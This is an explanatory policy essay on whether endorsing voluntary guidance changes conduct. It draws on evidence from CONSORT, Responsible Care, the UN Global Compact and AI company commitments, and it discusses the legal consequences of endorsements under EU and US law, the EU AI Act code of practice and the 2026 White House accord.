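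None of the evaluations was a randomised experiment, so selection could explain part or all of the difference. A journal with demanding editors is probably more likely both to endorse CONSORT and to publish well-reported trials. *Family medicine journals' endorsement of reporting guidelines and clinical trial registration* describes an early study that compared three famous journals that had adopted CONSORT with one that hadn't. Comparing the same journal before and after it endorsed the checklist removes differences between journals, but reporting may have been improving everywhere over the same period. Turner and colleagues also found only eleven evaluations that allowed this comparison, and 15 of the 27 measures had fewer than five evaluations each.

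Four of the five people who wrote the summary helped to lead CONSORT or worked for it. They disclosed this, and they cautiously conclude that endorsement "may benefit" the completeness of reporting.

Much less is known about other guidelines. Stevens, Shamseer and colleagues started with 101 consensus-based guidelines in *Relation of completeness of reporting of health research to journals' endorsement* (*BMJ*, 2014). Editors had endorsed dozens of guidelines, but the team found evaluations that compared journals by endorsement for only nine, and usable data for seven. Almost none of the differences were statistically significant. They concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show whether endorsement works, since a typical analysis covered fewer than 100 papers and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

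### Endorsing, requiring and checking

Turner and colleagues counted a journal as an endorser if it had published a supportive editorial, recommended CONSORT to authors, or required a completed checklist with each paper. Authors can ignore an editorial more easily than a checklist they must complete to submit, so grouping all three probably hides large differences in how closely authors follow CONSORT.

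Most journals that endorsed CONSORT did not require authors to use it. Shamseer and colleagues read the author instructions of 168 leading medical journals in 2014 and found that 106 (63%) mentioned CONSORT, up from 22% in 2003. Of those 106, 44 told authors that they must use it, and 38 required a completed checklist.

*Reporting preclinical anesthesia study (REPEAT)* compared anaesthesia papers in journals that endorsed guidelines for laboratory research with those in journals that didn't. In the endorsing journals, 59% of papers stated that they had followed reporting guidelines, against 0.8% in the others. Yet for most of the items the guidelines ask for, there was no significant difference in what the papers reported.

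Trials seem to be better reported in journals that require a checklist, though selection is a problem here too. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI* covers trials of medical AI, which have their own version of the CONSORT checklist, CONSORT-AI. The median trial reported 92% of the CONSORT-AI items in journals that required the ordinary CONSORT checklist, and 82% in journals that required neither.

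Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, ran the randomised experiment that the CONSORT evaluations lacked, using the ARRIVE guidelines for reporting animal research. *PLOS ONE* randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts either to its normal procedure or to a request that authors complete an ARRIVE checklist, stating where in the paper each item appeared. Trained reviewers, who didn't know which papers had received the request, then scored the 672 that the journal accepted.

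No paper in either group complied fully. That was a very demanding standard, so the results for the 38 separate parts of the checklist are more informative. Only one part improved, with the share of papers giving details of how the animals were kept rising from 52% to 74%. The request made no detectable difference to whether authors reported randomisation or blinding, which matter far more for judging whether a result is sound.

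In the *PLOS ONE* experiment, most authors filled in the checklist, but the journal's staff never compared the answers with the manuscripts, and they let a paper proceed if its authors ignored two requests. Other journals have gone further. Hair and colleagues cite research finding that reporting improved at *Nature* journals, compared with similar journals, after the *Nature* journals made a different checklist mandatory. Shamseer and colleagues describe a study of trial abstracts in which journals that emailed authors to ask for revisions published more complete abstracts than journals with no such policy. *Two Years Later*, an article on ARRIVE, calls endorsements of the guidelines "meaningless unless the signatories actually intend to implement them". The *PLOS ONE* experiment suggests that somebody also has to read the answers.

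### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

A journal can reject a paper that doesn't follow guidance it has endorsed. An association of companies has less power to make its members change their conduct, and is often less willing to use that power.

The American chemical industry created Responsible Care in 1989, when the industry's reputation was poor. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required all its members to adopt the programme, which had ten principles and more than 100 management practices but no targets for pollution. Companies had to reduce waste continually, but using less paper in their offices could count as a reduction. Members assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to make progress.

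King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with the rest of the industry from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, that were legally required to report their toxic emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members also improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was 0.045 a year on the researchers' scale of relative emissions, or roughly a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' annual improvement. Non-members' annual rate of reduction in absolute emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after 1989, while members' rose by about 2.

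The evidence does not show that Responsible Care made its members dirtier. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though this test was weak because few firms joined or left. Members may also have counted their emissions more thoroughly from the start, which would make them look worse. And the programme may have put pressure on non-members, in which case comparing the two groups understates its benefit. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half. But if membership had substantially improved members' performance, the improvement should have appeared somewhere in these figures, and it didn't.

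### The UN Global Compact

The United Nations Global Compact, launched in 2000, asks companies to support ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. A company joins when its chief executive sends a letter, and must then report on its progress. Nobody verifies the reports. In the period researchers studied, a company could miss reports for years before the Compact removed it. The Compact's founders thought companies would improve by learning from one another. The Compact's director said in 2010 that it "does not make judgments" about its members.

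Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, followed 2,950 large American companies, only 42 of them members of the UN Global Compact, from 2000 to 2010. They used a commercial agency's ratings, which list "strengths" (such as recycling programmes and human rights policies) separately from "concerns" (such as hazardous waste and labour controversies). A company can usually add a strength cheaply, but removing a concern can mean changing how it operates.

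Berliner and Prakash measured how much members' ratings changed after joining, and subtracted the change among non-members over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the two groups. The estimate would still be biased if companies tended to join just as their records were getting worse, so they also compared members only with similar companies. The results below are in standard deviations of the ratings across all companies.

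| Comparison | Change in strengths | Change in concerns |
|---|---|---|
| All non-members | +1.45 | +0.71 |
| Non-members of similar size and profits | +0.96 | +0.49 |
| Non-members of similar size and profits in the same sector | +0.89 | +0.36 |

Members gained concerns as well as strengths. In the first comparison, the increase in concerns was about half a concern per company, out of a possible eleven.

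Berliner and Prakash conclude that members took cheap steps and avoided expensive ones. The evidence for the cheap steps is good. The increase in concerns about members is harder to explain, because there is no obvious reason why joining would cause a company to pollute more or treat workers worse. Companies may join when they see trouble coming, and critics may look harder at a company that advertises its principles. Berliner and Prakash tested for extra scrutiny and the increase remained, though in that test they couldn't control for fixed differences between individual firms. The increase is half as large when members are compared with similar companies, which suggests that a good part of it comes from which companies choose to join. None of their tests found a reduction in concerns.

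### What outside checks changed

Responsible Care later changed its rules. In 2002 its defenders answered King and Lenox's findings by saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a security programme now had third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). Berliner and Prakash date third-party monitoring of Responsible Care to 2005, and cite a later study by Martina Vidovic and colleagues, which found that members began to pollute less than non-members after monitoring began.

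This comparison is the most useful in the literature because the programme and the industry stayed the same while the monitoring changed. It fits the evidence from journals, but it isn't an experiment, since other things also changed after 2005. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, written for the Tuck School of Business, King adds that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members. The American nuclear industry's safety institute could rely on the threat of regulation. King and Lenox recount that it twice gave the government regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

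Audits don't always work, though. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, requires them. Berliner and Prakash cite research finding that the standard improved American facilities' compliance with clean air law, but also research on British facilities that found no improvement. An auditor may check that a company has a management system without ever checking its emissions.

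### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House, the first major set that AI companies had made to a government. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous capabilities, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do.

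*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores the 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed on 76% of them before discussing the rest, which shows that some of the promises were vague.

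Companies scored worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of the 11 mostly don't develop models, so the promise barely applied to them. Others may have had good security but scored zero because the researchers found no public evidence of it. The 92% average on watermarking was high partly because companies that made no images or audio passed automatically.

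The scores can't show whether the promises changed anything, because Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, and none of them before July 2023. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but a company with a product to sell would do that anyway. The July 2023 signers averaged 69% and the September signers 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect.

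These results describe disclosures from before the present generation of models, and the method covered only what companies chose to publish. Outsiders have since examined some companies more closely. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, for instance, was done by evaluators with access inside the company, and the White House accord of September 2026 provides for outside auditors or evaluators.

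### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The promise that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 is easier to check. Each said it would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would explain how the company would identify severe risks and what it would do if it couldn't keep them low enough.

METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks by March 2025. Two of them, Magic and Nvidia, weren't among the original 16, so about ten of the 16 had done what they promised. That count includes xAI, which had published only a draft. xAI missed its own deadline for the final version and released it that August.

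The dates are better evidence of cause than the total. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind released one a few days before the Seoul summit, so the promise can't have been the reason for those. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit. They might have written frameworks eventually, but the deadline probably affected the timing. A specific promise with a deadline that anyone could check on a website seems to have had some effect.

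The 2026 International AI Safety Report counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks during 2025, so the practice has continued past the deadline. But a company can publish a framework without using it to decide which models to release, and counting documents won't show whether this has happened.

### How far this evidence applies to endorsing a process

The chemical companies, the Compact's members and the AI companies had all pledged to act, or at least to support specific principles. An organisation that endorses only the process behind the Evals-Consensus guidance promises less. It can skip a recommended practice without breaking a promise, unless it has also agreed to comply or explain. If even explicit pledges changed little without outside checks, endorsing a process could have even less effect, and the CONSORT figures would then be too optimistic.

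There are also reasons to expect more compliance. Cutting toxic emissions can require a new factory process, whereas a team that has already run an evaluation can document it in a day or two. The Compact's members did take easy steps. Endorsing a process also does little to protect a company with a bad record, so fewer companies may endorse it for that reason. And some endorsers, such as funders, can require others to follow the guidance, as journals do. Their endorsements could matter more than a laboratory's, provided they read what others submit.

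### A study that could measure the effect

Researchers could settle much of this by scoring published evaluation reports. They would collect reports by signatories of the Evals-Consensus statement and by similar organisations that didn't sign, some from the year before June 2026 and some from 2027. Reports from the second half of 2026 are best left out, because many of those evaluations were already under way when the guidance appeared. Two graders would score each report against the 73 agreed sub-items, after someone had removed the organisation's name and any mention of the guidance. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

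| | Year before June 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 50% of sub-items | 65% | +15 points |
| Non-signatories | 40% of sub-items | 50% | +10 points |

The estimated effect of endorsement is five points, because the signatories' figure rose by 15 points while everyone else's rose by ten. Comparing the two groups only in 2027 would overstate the effect at 15 points, since the signatories were already ten points ahead at the start.

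This estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate. The researchers could test this by also scoring reports from 2024 and early 2025, to see whether future signatories were already improving faster. They should analyse people who sat on the panel separately, since they knew the practices before June 2026. They should do the same for the companies in the White House accord, whose reports may improve because of auditors. Non-signatories can read the guidance too, so the study would measure the effect of endorsing it, not of publishing it.

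A field as small as AI evaluation may not produce enough reports in a year to detect an effect. In the CONSORT review, trials in endorsing journals scored 0.68 standard deviations higher overall. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large at the usual 5% level, the researchers would need about 68 independent reports in each of the four cells of the table, or 272 in all. An effect half as large would take four times as many. Reports from the same laboratory aren't independent, because the same people tend to write them in the same way, so the total would have to be higher.

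The researchers would need dated plans or test logs to check practices that seldom appear in reports, such as pilot runs, and not every organisation will share these records.

Nobody can randomise who endorses guidance, but the organisers could randomise whose reports are checked. They could ask a random half of the signatories to attach a completed checklist to each evaluation report, then have someone compare the two and return any report that doesn't match its checklist. If only that half's reports improved, the organisers would know to spend less time collecting signatures and more time checking reports.

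## When an endorsement becomes a binding commitment

Organisers can send back a report that doesn't match its checklist, but they can't impose fines, as regulators and courts sometimes can. Voluntary guidance creates no legal duties by itself, but a company that publicly supports it may later have to answer to a consumer authority, a customer or a judge for what it said. Its legal risk depends on how it worded its support and on whether any law or contract refers to the guidance.

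### How voluntary guidance acquires legal force

Lawmakers can refer to guidance without making it compulsory. Texas passed an AI law in 2025 that protects a company from liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as the voluntary one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies may still ignore the framework, but those that do can't use this defence.

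A contract can turn a recommendation into a duty. Suppose a health ministry buys a diagnostic system and requires the supplier to document its tests as the Evals-Consensus guidance recommends. A supplier that skips the documentation has broken its contract, even if it never endorsed the guidance. The ministry could enforce "list the settings of every test" but would struggle to enforce "consider a pilot where appropriate". The contract should also name an edition of the guidance, or the supplier's duties might change whenever the panel revised it.

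A court can also consider guidance as evidence of what a careful company does. In an American case, two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning in 1928 and lost their barges. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand ruled in 1932 that the owners were liable. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it doesn't settle the question, so a laboratory could lose a negligence case despite following all 27 Evals-Consensus recommendations, or win one despite ignoring a few.

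A court can consider guidance whether or not the defendant endorsed it, but an endorsement makes some defences harder. For example, a laboratory that endorsed the guidance can't easily argue that it had never heard of pilot runs. If the laboratory also published a reservation, that may help its defence, because its reasons were on record before anything went wrong.

Public bodies face a different risk, because in English law a clear and unqualified promise about how they will act can create a "legitimate expectation", which courts may enforce. A regulator that merely welcomes the guidance has made no such promise, but one that announces it will judge companies by the guidance may have trouble changing that policy without notice.

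### False claims about codes in European consumer law

Directive 2005/29/EC, the European Union's law on unfair commercial practices, covers what businesses tell consumers. Its annex lists practices that are unlawful in all circumstances, even if they influence nobody. Several concern endorsements:

- A business may not claim to have signed a code of conduct if it hasn't.
- It may not claim that a public or other body has endorsed a code if the body hasn't.
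- It may not claim that a public or private body has approved or endorsed the business or its product if the body hasn't, or if the business doesn't comply with the terms of the approval.

A company could breach the ban on falsely claiming that a body has endorsed a code if it told consumers that the European AI Office had endorsed AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, when the Office had not.

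A business that has signed a code can break the law by departing from it. Under Article 6, the commitment must be firm rather than aspirational, and it must be verifiable. The business must also have indicated in its marketing that the code binds it, and the breach must be likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision, such as a purchase, that they wouldn't otherwise have made.

"We list the settings of every test we publish" is a firm promise that is easy to verify, unlike "we strive for the highest standards in testing". It might still fall outside Article 6, because few people choose a chatbot subscription by whether its maker reports test settings. A promise that an outside evaluator checks every model before release is more likely to affect what they buy.

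The directive defines a code in terms of the businesses that agree to be bound by it. An organisation that supports only the process behind the Evals-Consensus guidance has not agreed to be bound by the guidance, so Article 6 would hardly apply to it. Lawmakers have amended the directive to be stricter about environmental promises. Since September 2026, it has treated a claim about future environmental performance as potentially misleading unless the business has a detailed public plan that an independent expert regularly checks.

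### Deception law in the United States

American law has no comparable list for codes of conduct, but Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in general. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The commission considers the overall impression, so a literally true sentence can still be deceptive.

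The commission has used this power to enforce voluntary pledges. American companies could choose whether to join Privacy Shield, a former framework for transferring personal data from Europe. Once they publicly promised to follow its principles, the commission could act against them for breaking the promise. It also brought cases against companies that claimed to belong to the framework when they had never completed the application or had let their membership lapse.

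General statements of principle are harder to enforce, but an American company can't assume that vague wording will protect it. After the chief executive of Hewlett-Packard violated the company's ethics code, shareholders argued that the code had misled them. A federal appeals court rejected their claim in 2017 because it considered such codes inherently aspirational. But in 2024 the highest court of the District of Columbia let an environmental group sue Coca-Cola under local consumer law, holding that aspirational statements can mislead people about what a company is doing.

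The FTC's current priorities make false statements riskier than poor products. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* describes the agency as having cut back enforcement over what AI products can do while still pursuing companies that allegedly lie about what their products can do.

### Supporting a process and promising to follow it

Under both systems, the main question is whether a company said something false that mattered to its customers. The laboratory can therefore compare possible endorsements by asking what would make each one untrue.

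| What the laboratory tells customers | What would make it untrue | How an outsider could find out |
|---|---|---|
| "We support the process behind this guidance" | It never examined the process, or opposed it in private | Only from internal documents |
| "We aim to follow this guidance" | It has made no serious attempt | From plans and budgets, with difficulty |
| "We follow this guidance" | It regularly departs from the recommendations | By comparing its reports with the guidance |
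| "All our evaluations follow all 27 recommendations" | A single exception | By finding that exception |

Support for a process exposes the laboratory least because it states only the laboratory's opinion. If a regulator found a badly documented test, that wouldn't prove the opinion was insincere, but it could directly contradict the statement "we follow this guidance".

Context can undo this protection. If the laboratory prints the guidance's logo beside the words "rigorously tested" on a sales page, customers may reasonably infer that the tests followed the guidance. A disclaimer at the bottom of the page might not correct that impression. The US rules on endorsements by organisations rest on similar assumptions about what the public will infer.

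### What signing the EU code gives a company

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and they can use its code of practice to show that they meet those duties. Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The transparency and copyright chapters are relevant to all providers, and the safety and security chapter only to those with the most advanced models.

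Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* calls this confirmation an "endorsement". The confirmation gives a company's signature legal value, which corporate endorsements could not do, however many there were.

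According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses on whether companies that have signed the code do what it describes. Companies that haven't signed must report their own measures and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, a law firm's guide, overstates the code's benefit by calling it a presumption of compliance. The Act reserves that presumption for formal European standards. Until those exist, companies can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still disagree.

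The Act provides for fines when a company breaches the Act itself, so departing from one measure in the code isn't automatically an offence. A signatory could argue that it had met the underlying duty in another way, but by signing it has given the regulator a detailed list to check its conduct against. Under the Act, the Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. This probably explains why Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected signatories to face smaller fines as well as less scrutiny. The US government exaggerated when it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, since Meta declined, but the advantages do put pressure on companies.

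The form must come from someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive. This makes clear who is speaking, which many endorsement lists leave in doubt. Signatories can withdraw at any time. If the text changes, the Commission invites them to sign the new version, so they don't automatically endorse wording they have never seen.

### Who signed the code and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 early signatories on 1 August 2025. At least one company on an earlier Commission list, Accexible, is missing from the current one. Outsiders can't tell from the names alone whether the company withdrew or the Commission corrected the list.

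Three of the largest developers responded to parts they disliked in different ways.

| Company | What it did | Its objection | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Signed everything | The rules could slow AI development in Europe | It can rely on all three chapters |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter | The copyright provisions overreach, and other parts harm innovation | It must show compliance on copyright and transparency by other means |
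| Meta | Refused to sign | The code creates legal uncertainty and goes beyond the Act | It must show compliance with everything by other means |

*Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that Google warned of unintended consequences when it announced that it would sign. The warning was an objection rather than a reservation, because it did not limit what Google agreed to. The Commission can hold Google to the copyright chapter just as it can a company that signed without complaint.

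xAI's partial signature does work as a reservation, and it has a price, because the company loses the benefits of the chapters it left out. The units are large, though. The Commission provides for opting out of whole chapters, so a company that dislikes one copyright measure has to accept it or give up the entire chapter. The laboratory with two objections to the Evals-Consensus guidance would find this frustrating if both objections fell in chapters it otherwise wanted to sign.

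Meta publicly refused to sign the code, so its position is known. Alibaba and DeepSeek aren't on the Commission's list either, but their absence doesn't show whether they rejected the code or never considered it. The Act applies to Meta whether or not it signs.

### What changed in August 2026

The duties behind the code began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). It can also evaluate models itself and, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), order a provider to take one off the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be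 fined up to €1.5 billion.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Most such developers outside China have signed at least the safety chapter, so some probably received requests even though they had signed.

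The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. These companies can be fined just for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

A signature therefore became both more valuable and more demanding. In 2025 the Commission promised to treat signatories that hadn't yet implemented everything as acting in good faith, partly because the code was new. More than a year later, a company would find it harder to ask for that patience. Soares quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation that wants active enforcement, as expecting the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

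### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act to give a signature legal value. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign.

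The accord describes four layers of control: internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Setting up a board committee is normally the board's decision, so some of the executives may have promised something they couldn't deliver alone.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". A former member of the US government's foreign investment review team disagreed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The critic pointed out that the companies only "believe" each of them "should" implement the four layers, and that they use the firmer "will" for little more than regular meetings about standards. Government lawyers would strike "believe" and "should" from an enforceable agreement, because nobody can prove a company has breached them.

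The signers of the White House AI accord say that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time and that, whatever the law requires, "each of our companies are committed to doing this" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). This is a promise to act, although it does not specify most of what the companies will do. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could, for example, hire an auditor to look at one model for a week and say it had kept its word.

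### How the December deadlines changed the promises

The accord contained no dates for the four layers. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on several dates, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Promise in September | Task agreed in December | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
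| An internal team to check the controls | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Whether the company announces a team |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who it is, if the company gives a name |
| Internal controls on models | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Whether the roadmap appears |
| An independent board committee | Aim to have it meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | Whether it met, if the company discloses this |

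A company that has not hired an auditor by New Year's Day will have missed a deadline, whereas in October nobody could have said it was late. But some of the wording is still weaker than the rest. In the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies "committed to" having minimum standards but only "will aim to" have the board committee meet. The pledges also remain voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish their work.

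A company that openly missed a deadline would break a promise but probably wouldn't deceive anyone, unless it had never intended to keep the promise. Telling customers that an independent auditor had checked a model when none had would be a false statement of fact, which the Federal Trade Commission could act on under existing law. The signers have made it easier to argue that such a statement would matter to customers, because the accord presents the four layers as a reason for customers and the public to trust the technology.

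Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the commission, is also a vice-chair of the task force and attended the December meeting. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that his commission was already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and that the task force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to them. This doesn't make the accord enforceable, but it means the companies made their dated promises in front of an official who could pursue them for lying about the results.

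### Whether endorsements should bind

Cautious organisations may refuse to endorse guidance, or insist on weaker text, if their endorsement can have legal consequences. But without that possibility, outsiders have less reason to rely on the endorsement.

Supporters of binding endorsements can point out that many pledges have had little effect without outside checks. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). A binding promise is also a better signal than one that can be broken without consequence.

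A binding commitment can still attract many signatories. After the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, unions and clothing brands drew up a safety accord that let unions take brands to arbitration. More than 200 brands joined. Gap objected to the legal liability, and it and Walmart helped found a rival programme that stayed far smaller. Unions later brought two arbitration cases under the accord, and one brand settled for $2.3 million. Brands were under exceptional pressure after the disaster, so organisers of AI guidance can't count on the same response.

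The best argument against binding endorsements is that they could make the guidance worse. When a company knows that its endorsement may be cited in court, its lawyers will ask for softer wording, such as "consider" and "where appropriate". Panellists from laboratories might also rate a demanding practice lower if a favourable rating could create a legal duty for their employers. Because the science is young, some recommendations will probably turn out to be wrong, and companies would have to keep following them until somebody revised the text. Binding endorsements can also drive away organisations that take promises seriously, because such organisations tend to read commitments most carefully.

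The precision of the promise can determine whether a careful laboratory signs. Suppose a place on the list is worth $100,000 to a laboratory, and losing a lawsuit over a broken promise would cost $20 million. If the promise is precise, a careful laboratory has a 0.2% chance of losing, an expected cost of $40,000, so it signs. A careless one has a 2% chance, an expected cost of $400,000, so it doesn't. If the promise is vague, nobody can predict what a court would count as a breach. The careful laboratory's risk might then rise to 1%, an expected cost of $200,000, and it wouldn't sign either.

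Organisers should ask for firm promises only on practices that are specific enough to check, and let organisations support the wider process without promising anything. Many more organisations could then endorse the guidance, and outsiders would know which of them had accepted an obligation.

A law can ease the dilemma further by applying to everyone. Meta signed the White House accord but not the European code, while Microsoft signed the code but not the accord. Their reasons may have had little to do with legal risk, and Microsoft may never have been asked to sign the accord. But Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, so European officials can do without a company's signature on the code. Microsoft has no obligations under the accord, which covers only the companies that chose to sign it.

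### What careful wording can settle

An endorser can state which edition it supports, whether it supports the process or the recommendations, which of its products or teams any promise covers, and when the promise expires. These details prevent honest misunderstandings and would help the endorser if someone later accused it of breaking a promise it never made.

A laboratory that endorses guidance can't control all the consequences. Adding "this statement is not legally binding" may prevent the endorsement from forming a contract, but it doesn't correct a false claim made to customers. The laboratory also can't stop a judge from treating the guidance as evidence of reasonable care, a legislature from referring to it, or a customer from writing it into a contract. The organisers may print only its logo, without the disclaimer.

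In the statement suggested earlier, the laboratory promises to follow the guidance in its own evaluations and to publish a reason whenever it doesn't. That promise is firm, and anyone who reads the laboratory's reports can check much of it. A cautious lawyer might ask the laboratory to delete the promise and keep the praise for the panel's methods. The laboratory would be safer, but its customers would no longer know whether it intended to change how it runs its tests.
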